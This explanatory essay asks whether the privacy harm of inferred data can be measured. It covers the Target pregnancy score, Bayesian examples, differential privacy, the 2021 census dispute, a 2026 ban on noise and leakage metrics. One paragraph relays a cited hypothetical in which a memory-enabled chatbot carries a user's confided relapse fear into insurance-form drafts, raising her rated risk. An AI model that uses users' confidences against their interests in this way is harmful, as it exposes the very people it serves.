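# Can the privacy harm done by inferences be measured?

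## What inferred information is and why its harm is hard to count

Companies, governments and AI systems can work out things about people that those people never told them. A retailer can guess from a basket of ordinary goods that a customer is pregnant, and a lender can guess from an address how likely someone is to repay. These conclusions are usually probabilities, and some are wrong. The people they describe seldom learn of them. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued for more than a decade about how much privacy people lose this way, how much harm follows, and whether either can be measured.

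The harm is hard to count partly because of where the information comes from. Privacy law still treats information as something a person gives, according to *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, whereas inferred data are "not handed over" but built.

### Disclosed, observed and inferred data

Disclosed data are what a person knowingly gives to someone, such as a date of birth on a form. Observed data are records of behaviour, such as purchases or location, which accumulate whether or not the person thinks about them. Inferred data are conclusions, true or false, that someone draws about a person from other data. When the conclusion is a characteristic such as health or religion, researchers call this attribute inference. Many of these characteristics are also sensitive data, which the law protects more strictly.

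The best-known example comes from the American retailer Target. Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a New York Times Magazine article, described how the company gave shoppers a code, the Guest ID, and linked it to their card and coupon purchases, survey answers and website visits. Its marketers wanted to reach women in the second trimester of pregnancy, before public birth records alerted other retailers. Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, compared the due dates that women had volunteered on the store's baby-shower registry with what those women bought. They tended to buy unscented lotion early in the second trimester and mineral supplements in the first 20 weeks. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date. He then applied the model to every regular female shopper in Target's national database and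 produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

The due dates were disclosed data, the purchases were observed data, and the scores were inferred data. The pattern mostly exposed women other than those who supplied it. A shopper who had never used the registry could still get a score because other women had entered their due dates in it.

Target dealt directly with these customers. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, contrasts Target with Clearview AI, which had no connection to the people it identified. Clearview scraped millions of photographs from sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn to build a face-recognition service for police.

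The account of the model in the Target story comes from a named employee, Pole, who spoke on the record. Pole had also described the project in a talk in October 2010, at a conference run by Eric Siegel. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) includes Siegel's recollections of the talk, during which he looked around the room for a reaction and saw none. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but declined to identify any.

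The evidence for the famous part of the story is weaker. A man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis, angry that his daughter, still in high school, had received coupons for cribs and baby clothes. Some days later he apologised, because she was pregnant and due in August. Duhigg heard this from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Nothing in his article ties the mailing to Pole's score, and Siegel calls the link unsubstantiated. Piatetsky adds that a mailer that alarmed a father does not fit the programme, because Target deliberately scattered its baby offers among advertisements for products such as lawn mowers. However, Duhigg does not say when Target began doing this, and it may have been after the mailing.

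An employee made up the article's only accuracy figure, 87%, for a fictional shopper, Jenny Ward of Atlanta, to explain how the scoring worked, so it isn't a measurement either. *Incident 170* in the AI Incident Database also places the real family in Atlanta, perhaps because someone confused them with Ward.

Target never published how often the score was right. The commentator Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, suspected that the company mixed its offers because many of the booklets would reach women who were not pregnant, and simple arithmetic makes this plausible.

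### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a medical condition affects 2% of people. A certain shopping pattern appears in 60% of those who have the condition and in 6% of those who do not. A shop flags everyone who shows the pattern. Among 10,000 customers the result looks like this:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 588 | 708 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,212 | 9,292 |
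| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Before looking at the purchases, the shop should give any customer a 2% chance of having the condition. This is the prior. For a flagged customer the chance rises to 120 out of 708, or about 17%, which is the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.06) = 0.012 / 0.0708 ≈ 0.17

The pattern is ten times as common among people with the condition as among people without it, but five out of six flagged customers do not have the condition because healthy customers are so numerous. The absence of a flag also reveals information about a customer, since it lowers the chance that they have the condition from 2% to about 0.9%.

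The 17% overstates what the purchases revealed, because the shop could have guessed 2% without them. This 2% is the baseline, which is what an observer could have guessed about the person without the data in question. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a study of search records prepared for release under the EU's Digital Markets Act, defines "inferential disclosure" as only what someone learns about an individual beyond an appropriate baseline.

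The baseline depends on what the observer already knows from elsewhere, which is called auxiliary information. Here it might be the customer's age. If 20% of people in her age group have the condition, and the pattern is as informative for them as for everyone else, the same flag raises the probability from 20% to 71% for an observer who knows her age. That is an increase of 51 percentage points, compared with 15 for an observer who sees the same purchases but doesn't know her age.

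### Loss, violation and harm

A privacy loss is a change in what an observer can justifiably believe about a person. The term assigns no blame. A violation is a breach of the person's rights. A privacy harm is a setback, such as a refusal, a higher price or distress, that follows from a privacy loss or a false inference. Not all writers use the terms this way. The law professor Ignacio Cofone, whose book *The Privacy Fallacy* is the subject of Zeide's *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (2024), uses "privacy harm" for the wrong itself and "consequential harm" for the damage that comes later.

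Cofone and Robertson (2018), in *Privacy Harms*, express mathematically the idea that privacy loss comes in degrees. They imagine an employer, Ben, who wants to know how good a worker Abby is. He starts from what he knows about workers in general and updates as clues come in. They measure Abby's privacy as the standard deviation of his remaining uncertainty, so each clue that narrows it reduces her privacy.

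This works well for a quantity such as productivity but gives an odd result for the shopping example. A yes-or-no fact with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.14 at 2% and 0.38 at 17%. The shop has become less certain, so the flagged customer would count as having gained privacy. Cofone and Robertson notice the same effect with a startling rumour about a politician, and they classify the damage as reputational instead. That is hard to accept for the 120 customers who have the condition, since the shop's belief about them has moved closer to the truth. Defining the loss as a change in justified belief avoids the problem.

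A loss of privacy can occur without a violation or any further consequence. Zeide gives the example of Google improving its estimate of what someone would pay for a flight. The person may never know, and nothing may come of it. A violation can also occur without a loss, as when a clerk opens a neighbour's medical file without permission but learns nothing new, because it mentions only the broken leg he had already seen in plaster.

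Whether a violation can be harmless is more contested. Calo (2011), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, recognises two kinds of harm: subjective harm, the perception of unwanted observation, and objective harm, the unanticipated or coerced use of information against the person it concerns. On that account, an undiscovered Peeping Tom does no privacy harm, because his victim is unaware of him and nothing he sees is used against them. Cofone would still count a wrong if someone exploited a person's information for gain without their knowledge. This disagreement affects measurement because a hidden watcher who adds nothing to a count of setbacks may still add to a count of wrongs.

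Harm can also arise when nobody has broken the law. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who has a legal right not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot, whose memory feature is on, about a fear of relapse. Later the same chatbot helps to fill in an insurance form. Its draft answers never mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Every step has a legal basis, and each was necessary to the outcome. KC and colleagues call this a compositional harm because a reviewer who checked any one step would rightly find nothing wrong. The example shows that such a chain is possible, but not how common it is.

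False inferences harm people too. If an insurer raised premiums for all 708 flagged customers, 588 of them would pay more because of an illness they do not have. In a real case that Zeide recounts, the credit bureau TransUnion wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists in their credit reports. Anyone who believed the label knew less about those people than before, so a measure that records only accurate knowledge would miss this damage.

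### Why the harm may be impossible to estimate in advance

The sceptical argument runs in five steps.

1. An inference gives a probability, so what an observer has learned is a matter of degree.
2. The size of that probability depends on the observer's auxiliary information, which the person handing over the data cannot see.
3. New inferences become possible after collection, as methods improve and other datasets appear. These are post-data inferences, and they often serve a purpose that nobody foresaw.
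4. The harm depends on what someone later does with the inference.
5. Therefore nobody can estimate the harm at the moment when the data are handed over.

In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) pointed out that nobody can take published data back, while the tools for exploiting them keep improving. They concluded that the probability of a future privacy violation is "essentially unknowable". An earlier finding gives this some support. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out the great majority of Americans, which made datasets that already contained those fields vulnerable even though the data had not changed. Narayanan and colleagues also noted that privacy loss is a matter of degree. If an analyst can narrow Alice's medical record down to ten candidates, nine of which show liver cancer, her privacy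 has suffered even though the analyst has not found her record.

Their claim is too narrow to support the five-step argument. It covers public data releases from which someone has removed names and other identifiers case by case. A retailer, by contrast, can still delete or lock up a private database. They also made an exception for methods with a provable guarantee, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Finally, they discussed the chance of a violation, not how much damage it would do.

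*What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) states that real-world harms are harder to estimate than the risk of disclosure, because even if an adversary learns someone's secret, it is difficult to predict what the adversary will do with it. The study of EU search records makes a similar distinction. Its motivated intruder test, in which testers try to pick out individuals in a dataset, is not designed to establish whether harm follows.

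Recent writing extends the point to AI. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that people who do not know what AI can infer are "flying blind" when they agree to share data, and he bases a broader criticism of privacy law on this. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, goes further and argues that even a model's developers may not know what it will later be able to infer. If that is right, a longer privacy notice would not help, because the company could not list future inferences in it.

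### The case for putting a number on it

Insurers and courts routinely put figures on uncertain losses. A motor insurer cannot predict which of its customers will crash, but it can set premiums because it can estimate how many in ten thousand will. A reliable 17% is the kind of figure it works with. A court that compensates an injured child for lost earnings has to estimate what the child would have earned. So the first step of the sceptical argument does little to support its conclusion.

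Several privacy scholars have proposed ways to measure privacy harm. Calo would rank subjective harms by multiplying a person's aversion to being watched by the extent of the watching. Street cameras, which people might mind only a little (two out of ten, say), could still score eight out of ten for harm if they are everywhere. He gives no unit for either quantity, so his method ranks harms more than it prices them. Cofone, in *Certifying Privacy Class Actions*, suggests that courts group claimants by "opacity loss", which is tied to the probabilistic knowledge that a third party has gained. Organisations already try to quantify risk before they process data, and Polonetsky and Tene, in *Privacy and Big Data*, note that privacy impact assessments are increasingly common in business and government.

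Privacy experts disagree about what kind of attacker to assume. Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro, who defend the removal of identifiers, discounted a study showing that four points in place and time single out 95% of people in a mobile-phone dataset. They said that the researchers had not identified anyone and that four such points are hard to get. Narayanan and Felten, in *No Silver Bullet*, replied that many people post exactly that information on social networks. They called attempts to quantify the protection from removing identifiers unscientific because such attempts assume an unrealistically limited attacker. Both sides accept that the protection depends on what an attacker knows, but they disagree about whether anyone can responsibly assume a figure for that knowledge.

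In the shopping example, the shop might sell its flags to an insurer, who would charge each flagged customer an extra $500. If the sale were certain, the expected cost per customer would be 708/10,000 × $500, or about $35. With a 1% chance of a sale, it would be 35 cents, and with a 50% chance, nearly $18. The statistics of the inference are known in all three cases, so the fifty-fold gap between the last two comes entirely from not knowing what the shop will do. The harm can still be estimated, but the estimate is only as accurate as the assumption about later use, and it leaves out any use nobody has thought of.

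A motor insurer narrows that kind of gap with records of past claims, but harm from inferences leaves few such records. If software judges someone unlikely to suit a job and never shows her the advertisement, she has no refusal to complain about. Zeide observes that in such cases neither the loss nor the damage is readily apparent, even afterwards. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* says of data brokers that giving individuals control works tolerably well when a particular harm can be traced to a particular disclosure, but fails when the harm comes from many sources combined. The record of past losses from inferences may be missing because nobody has gathered it, or because much of it cannot be gathered.

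This raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can estimate the harm and, if so, whether they can do it when the data change hands or only after somebody has drawn an inference and acted on it. The second is whether anyone can find the inference channels, the routes by which permitted data, combined with other knowledge, reveal a fact that was meant to stay private. The third is what the law should do about inferences whose harm nobody can confidently estimate or rule out.

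## Mathematical limits on preventing inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let an observer learn anything about an individual that the observer could not have learned without it. A publisher who met this standard would cause no privacy loss, so there would be no harm to measure. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet it in general.

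### Why useful statistics leave a route open

In their example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An observer knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This clue reveals little by itself, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, the observer can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall.

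The inference works even if Gross is not in the database. The Lithuanian average is the same whether or not anyone measured her, and only the clue connects her to it. So deleting her record, if she has one, could not protect her.

The general proof replaces the subtraction with a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random string known to both sender and receiver. Readers of a useful release learn something they could not have predicted. A standard procedure can extract from those unpredictable answers a string of bits that looks random to anyone who has not seen the release. Suppose the string is 0110 and somebody's diagnosis is coded as 1011. Writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree gives 1101. An observer who has only 1101 learns almost nothing about the diagnosis, but one who also has the release can work out 0110 and recover the diagnosis.

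Adding noise does not prevent this, because an observer can use an error-correcting code to rebuild the same string from approximate answers, provided the answers are close enough to the truth to be useful. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not, but with a public database the reader and the eavesdropper may be the same person.

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". They proved that a damaging clue exists for every useful release, but not that anyone has it, and they did not estimate how often anyone would. Milder clues are common, though. A colleague may know that someone earns slightly more than the average for her pay grade, and a shop knows what its customers buy.

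Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, showed that some attacker can exploit a data release if it lets a reader tell certain possible datasets apart. If a reader can do this with a probability above 1 − α, where α is small, then there is a way the data could have arisen under which a secret is equally likely to be yes or no before the release, but the attacker can guess it correctly afterwards with a probability of at least 1 − α.

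Suppose a hospital publishes a flu count with some noise in it, but readers can still reliably tell a winter with 100 cases from one with 200. An attacker knows that the extra 100 cases could only come from an outbreak at Bob's workplace, which would certainly have infected Bob. Before seeing the count, the attacker thinks an outbreak is as likely as not, and afterwards is almost sure whether Bob had flu.

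Anyone who promises that useful statistics will reveal little about Bob is therefore assuming something about how the data were generated, especially how Bob's data relate to other people's. The hospital might assume that people catch flu independently, in which case the count reveals very little about him. Kifer and Machanavajjhala used this argument against popular claims that differential privacy works without any assumptions about the data. In one of their examples, Bob's presence in a social network leads two of his friends to connect. Removing Bob's record leaves that connection in the data as evidence that he took part.

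### What differential privacy promises

Dwork and the computer scientist Frank McSherry responded to the impossibility result by making a narrower promise. Dalenius had compared what an observer knows with and without the database. Differential privacy compares two databases that are identical except that one of them contains an additional person's record. A randomised procedure K satisfies it if, for every such pair D₁ and D₂, taken in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

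Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(epsilon) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Epsilon limits the ratio between the probability of a result with a person's record and its probability without that record. When epsilon is 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it. The limit is about 2.7 times when epsilon is 1, and about 20 times when it is 3. If epsilon were zero for everybody, the output would not depend on the data.

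Agencies usually achieve this by adding random noise. One person can change a count by at most one, so there must be enough noise to obscure a difference of one. The noise is often drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero, with an average absolute error of 1/epsilon. When epsilon is 0.5, the average error is 2. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but can badly distort a count of 3, so the method causes the most trouble in statistics about small places and small minorities.

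The formula concerns the probabilities of outputs, whereas a privacy loss is a change in belief. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) relate the two in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*. They use a close variant of the definition, in which the two databases differ in the contents of one person's record. If people's records are independent, the odds a reader gives to a fact in someone's record can change by a factor of at most exp(epsilon). Starting from the 2% in the shopping example, an epsilon of 0.1 allows a rise to 2.2% and an epsilon of 1 a rise to 5.3%. The shop's jump from 2% to 17% multiplied the odds by ten, which would require an epsilon of about 2.3.

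Epsilon caps the privacy loss a person can suffer by taking part, but the actual loss may be much smaller. Epsilon also does not measure harm, since the same value could apply to a survey of favourite colours and to a register of HIV tests.

Dwork and Naor acknowledge that differential privacy offers a narrow guarantee. If an insurer consults a differentially private database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, her presence in the database will not significantly affect her chance of being covered. They add that "a bad disclosure can still occur", since the guarantee is only that her own record will not cause it.

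### A person who is not in the data

Suppose the shop in the earlier example learned from a differentially private medical study of patients' purchases that 60% of people with the condition show the pattern, compared with 6% of people without it. Maria shops there but took no part in the study. Her data could not have affected the published figures, so her epsilon is zero. Yet when the shop finds the pattern in her purchases, the study lets it raise its estimate of the chance that she has the condition from 2% to 17%.

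The noise makes almost no difference to Maria. If it had changed the published figures to 61% and 5.9%, the shop would still have arrived at 17%. Taking part in the study would also have made little difference, because with a small epsilon the study would have produced much the same figures with her record. She could have avoided the inference only if she had kept her purchases from the shop or the shop had chosen not to apply the pattern to her.

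This is the Terry Gross problem without the contrived clue. Maria's shopping basket is the auxiliary information, and nobody designed it to reveal anything.

### Relatives and other correlated people

Data about one person can also reveal something about another because the two are alike. Ghosh and Kleinberg give the example of a genetic database, in which a person's privacy depends partly on her siblings' records. They measure the effect as "inferential privacy", ν (the Greek letter nu), where exp(ν) is the largest factor by which a release can change the odds of a fact about someone. ν equals epsilon when records are independent, but it can be much larger when they are correlated.

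The simplest case is a pair of twins, Athena and Adina, whose records are identical in every possible database. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record. But if Athena's record changes from healthy to ill, Adina's must change too, and each change can multiply the probability of a given output by up to exp(epsilon). A reader's odds that Athena is ill can therefore change by a factor of up to exp(2 × epsilon). With *n* identical people, ν, the exponent in this limit, rises to *n* × epsilon.

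Real populations are rarely so extreme, and Ghosh and Kleinberg found a condition under which the extra inference stays bounded. Each entry in their table of influences measures how strongly one person's data can affect what an observer believes about another's. If the influences on each person add up to no more than 1 − δ, for some δ above zero, then ν is at most 2 × epsilon/δ. A regulator can therefore hold ν to a target by requiring an epsilon of δν/2.

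The table below applies these limits to a fact that starts at 2%, with epsilon fixed at 0.1.

| How people's data are related | Limit on ν | Highest probability a reader could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Identical twins | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| Influences add up to at most 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.0% |
| Ten identical people | 1 | 5.3% |
| Influences add up to at most 0.9 | 2 | 13% |
| Thirty identical people | 3 | 29% |

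When the influences add up to more than 1, the ratio between ν and epsilon has no general limit. Ghosh and Kleinberg also show that small increases in correlation can have enormous effects, much as a small drop in temperature can turn water into ice. When people's data are positively correlated, even the common method of adding Laplace noise to a total produces the worst case.

To use the bound, an agency would have to know δ, and it is hard to see how it could. The influences depend on what the attacker already knows, so the agency would have to estimate the attacker's knowledge before publishing. Kifer and Machanavajjhala said that nobody could avoid this kind of assumption.

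The bound does not protect Maria either, because it assumes that the observer already knows how the data are distributed, but the shop learned the pattern from the study itself. To an observer who does not yet know how common a pattern is, each patient's record is weak evidence about every other person. In a large population, this evidence can add up to more than the theorem allows.

### The census dispute of 2021

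The difference between learning about a participant and learning about a population became a subject of public argument when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau had relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges attributes between records at random. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the Bureau then discovered that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. The Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

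On 28 April 2021 the Bureau released demonstration data and gave the public a month to comment. Kenny, Kuriwaki, McCartan and colleagues (2021) responded with a working paper, later published as *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*. Most of the paper concerned electoral districts, but one part tested whether the new system stopped people from predicting a voter's ethnicity.

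They used a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with the ethnic make-up of the census block where they live. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 Hispanic people has a certain surname, compared with one in 5,000 other people. The surname is then 50 times as common among Hispanic people. In a block that is 20% Hispanic, the odds that a resident with this surname is Hispanic are 20/80 × 50, or 12.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. In a block that is 2% Hispanic, the probability is only 51%.

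Kenny and colleagues built three such predictors. One used the 2010 census data, which the Bureau had already protected by swapping, and the other two used versions of those data with differential privacy applied as well. They tested them on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, and the predictions from the differentially private versions appeared as accurate as those from the data protected only by swapping. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system "may not provide universal privacy protection".

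In June 2021, ten specialists in privacy and cryptography, including Dwork and Naor, called Kenny and colleagues' argument "a common but serious mistake" in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). Their example is Mr S, a smoker born after medical studies established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that he smokes can conclude that his risk of cancer is higher than average, but they argued that the studies did not violate his privacy. Saying otherwise would "define science to be a privacy attack". The predictor likewise captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity across a whole population, and a person who moves house or changes her name will get a different prediction. On this view, Kenny and colleagues had shown that the protected data were still good for research, as the design intended.

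The reply is right that differential privacy's guarantee covers the effect of one person's census form, which the experiment did not test. Testing it would require rebuilding the predictor without a particular voter's form and checking whether the prediction for her changed. In the invented block, noise that turned 20% into 18% would lower the prediction only from 93% to 92%, so it is not surprising that the predictions remained accurate after noise was added.

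An average over 5.8 million voters can also hide the noise's effect on the people it protects most. If only one family lives in a block, an exact table of the block's ethnic make-up reveals that family's answers. The new system could protect many such families while barely changing the average accuracy across the state.

The comparison also lacked the baseline needed to measure the privacy loss from publication. All three predictors used census data, so their similar scores do not show how much the census adds to what someone could guess from a surname alone. Bun and colleagues say that the Bureau's 2010 protection was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. The figure they cite also needs a baseline, because someone who knows that nearly everyone in a block is white and over 65 will guess many of the answers correctly without reconstructing anything.

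The reply's claim that the prediction "is not about the individual" is too strong. The pattern describes a population, but a campaign that applies it to a list of voters ends up with a probability beside each name. If someone acts on a voter's number, it makes no difference to her that she would have got a different one at another address. Similarly, the studies did Mr S no wrong, but an insurer who learns that he smokes and raises his premium has used them to form a belief about him. One can hold the insurer responsible for that without classifying scientific research as an attack.

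The reply is also in some tension with what two of its signatories, Dwork and Naor, wrote in 2010. They described the discovery of Terry Gross's height as a "compromise" that could happen even if she was not in the database. An observer reaches a conclusion about Mr S in the same way, by combining a published statistic with something known about him personally. The conclusion about Gross is exact and the one about Mr S is probabilistic, but the reply's argument does not depend on that difference.

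Kenny and colleagues put the point more carefully in the published version of their paper, writing that the system does not prevent accurate predictions of a person's race and ethnicity. That is correct, and it is consistent with everything in the reply about the guarantee. Kenny and colleagues used "privacy" to mean protection from correct guesses about a person, while in the reply it meant protection of the answers on a form.

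The reply gives a good reason to think that the Bureau kept its promise to the people who filled in the forms, but neither side measured whether the predictions left anyone worse off. A mapmaker can use predicted ethnicity to weaken a minority's vote, and a regulator can use the same predictions to check whether a lender discriminates.

### The American ban on noise

Five years later the US government rejected the method itself. The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), effective 4 June 2026. It bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product they disseminate. The agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, such as rounded figures or age ranges, and may withhold figures only as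 a last resort. The order also provides that the policy should not be read as conflicting with other law, so the statutes that require the agencies to keep people's answers confidential still apply.

The order names accuracy as a primary objective but does not explain why the Department changed its policy. According to North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026), officials have since said publicly that noise reduces trust because advanced techniques are difficult to explain. The Census Bureau's guidance, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), treats swapping and synthetic data as forms of noise, so the order also rules out swapping, the method the Bureau used before 2020.

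The order makes differential privacy impossible without mentioning it. Suppose an agency rounds every count to the nearest ten, so that 44 becomes 40 and 45 becomes 50. An observer who knows of 44 people in a town with a certain condition, and is unsure only about Maria, learns from a published 50 that she has it too. The probability that the agency publishes 50 is 1 with Maria's record and 0 without it, so no finite epsilon can satisfy the formula. The same holds for any fixed rule whose output ever depends on a single record.

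Not every coarse table without a guarantee is dangerous, since few observers know 44 of the 45 people. Desfontaines accepts that coarsening and suppression can work when an agency publishes a small number of very general statistics. He objects to relying on them for products such as the census, which contain many figures about small groups. An attacker can treat those figures as a system of equations, which is far easier to solve when every figure is exact. He predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". Desfontaines signed the 2021 reply and runs a privacy consultancy, so he has a stake, but others share the concern. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), also expects less privacy, less usable data or both, and notes that even critics of the 2020 method are worried. It also says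 that rounding is in many cases less accurate than the newer methods.

The ban could better protect people like Maria, who are exposed by patterns rather than by their own records, although its critics fear the opposite. Noise barely changed the surname predictions, but coarser geography would make them less accurate. If the Bureau published ethnicity only for a whole county that is 10% Hispanic, the prediction for the invented surname would be 85% everywhere in the county, down from 93% in the first block and up from 51% in the second, where it would be badly wrong. Researchers and regulators who depend on the same local detail would also lose it.

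The order has already disrupted one major survey. On 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was assessing the order's impact and had not yet decided when to release the one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, which covers subjects such as income and housing. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the bureau's leaders had told a statistics conference two days earlier that they were not discontinuing any data products. The estimates came out on 29 October, and the Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that distributes census data, shared an analysis that described them as the survey's first release under the new policy. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing the five-year estimates in January 2027.

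There was no sign of a repeal by early December, and much of the change is still to come. The Census Bureau plans to complete the survey's transition by 2029 and to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Products already published, including the 2020 census, will not change. Congress could block changes at the Bureau by attaching conditions to its funding, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026). A new administration could also revoke the order before the 2030 count, as NPR noted in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), but by then the Bureau will have spent years preparing for a census without noise.

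## Ways to put a number on what an observer has learned

In the shopping example, a shop uses a customer's purchases to raise its estimate of the chance that she has a medical condition from 2% to 17%. Epsilon doesn't describe this change, because it applies to published results and not to what a shop sees in a customer's own basket. Researchers in computer security and information theory have proposed several measures that describe it. For the same flag, these measures give results ranging from a tenfold increase to zero.

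### Comparing before and after

The most direct measure divides the posterior by the prior:

Pr(condition | flag) / Pr(condition) = 0.169 / 0.02 ≈ 8.5

*On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (Wang and Tay, 2023) uses this ratio to define a privacy standard. Data meet the standard if the ratio stays between 1/k and k for every possible secret and observation, where the publisher picks the limit k. The lower limit matters for a customer without the flag, whose ratio is 0.43.

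The change in odds is slightly different:

(0.169 / 0.831) / (0.02 / 0.98) = 10

This equals 60%, the frequency of the pattern among people with the condition, divided by 6%, its frequency among people without it. The result, 10, therefore measures the strength of the evidence and does not depend on what the shop believed beforehand.

Subtracting instead gives a rise of 15 percentage points. Statisticians disagree about whether to divide or subtract. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) quote critics who think relative measures are the wrong ones. The critics argue that a person may not mind a large relative increase if the risk remains low, but will care about a small increase if the risk is already high. Kazan and colleagues reply that a limit on the odds also limits the difference. If the odds can rise by a factor of at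 most k, the probability can rise by at most (√k − 1)/(√k + 1). For the shop's factor of 10, the largest possible rise is 52 percentage points, which occurs when the observer starts at 24%.

The reply shows that one guarantee can limit both quantities, but it doesn't settle which one to report. A tenfold change in odds raises the probability an observer assigns from 0.001% to 0.01% for one person and from 10% to 53% for another, and few people would call those equal losses.

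### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty on average. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible answers, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.141 bits for a 2% chance. The formula is:

mutual information = entropy before − average entropy after = 0.141 − 0.113 ≈ 0.029 bits

The flags therefore remove about a fifth of the shop's uncertainty about its customers' health. Engineers like mutual information because it is a single number that they can estimate from samples and minimise when designing a system. Wang and Tay point out that its practical meaning is clear in communication and data compression but not in privacy. It is hard to explain to a customer what a loss of 0.029 bits means for her.

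The average also covers 9,292 customers without a flag, about whom the shop learned almost nothing. For a flagged customer, entropy rises from 0.14 bits before the flag to 0.66 bits after it. Subtracting the second figure from the first to measure what the shop learned about her therefore has the same defect as Cofone and Robertson's standard deviation.

Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, give a starker case. A secret code is 00, 10 or 11, and an observer thinks that 00 has a probability of 7/8. A program's output then rules out 00. The observer now knows the first digit for certain, yet the entropy has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using the same probability distribution both to guide the observer's guess and to judge how good that guess is. They propose separating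 the two uses and comparing both the old belief and the new one with the best available estimate of the truth. By this measure, the observer of the code has learned 3 bits. The shop has learned 0.32 bits about a flagged customer and 0.006 bits about an unflagged one, which average out to the same 0.029.

Measuring against each customer's actual health also splits the 0.32 bits in two. The shop gained 3.1 bits about each of the 120 flagged customers who have the condition and lost 0.24 bits about each of the 588 who don't, because its belief in the correct answer for them fell from 98% to 83%. This answers the objection that a measure of knowledge must overlook false inferences, but only someone who knows the customers' real diagnoses could do the calculation.

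### The best single guess

Min-entropy leakage comes from the study of passwords and other secrets that an attacker tries to guess in one go. It compares the chance of a correct guess with and without the observation:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing correctly after / chance of guessing correctly before)

Before the shop sees any purchases, its best guess is "no condition" for everyone, which is right 98% of the time. After it sees them, that is still the best guess, even for a flagged customer, so it is still right 98% of the time. The leakage is log₂ 1, or zero.

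This measure suits a thief with one attempt at a safe, but it works poorly for rare medical conditions. A flag doesn't register until it raises someone's probability of having the condition above 50%, and people can be harmed long before that. For example, an insurer can charge a customer more without thinking she is probably ill.

### What the information is worth to the observer

A generalisation called g-leakage takes the observer's aims into account. The analyst defines a gain function, *g*, which gives the value of each action to the observer in each possible state of the world. The observer picks the action with the highest expected gain, and the leakage is the improvement in that gain. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) treats min-entropy leakage as the special case in which a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0.

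Alvim, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Flexible and scalable privacy assessment for very large datasets*, give the example of someone who wins $4 for correctly guessing a stranger's native language. Of four possible strangers, two speak German, one English and one Portuguese, so guessing German has an expected gain of $2. Seeing the stranger's sex and approximate age raises the expected gain to $3. They developed the approach for Brazil's education statistics agency, which publishes about 50 million student records a year. They argue that ministers are unlikely to act on a fall in conditional entropy but will take notice of a sum of money.

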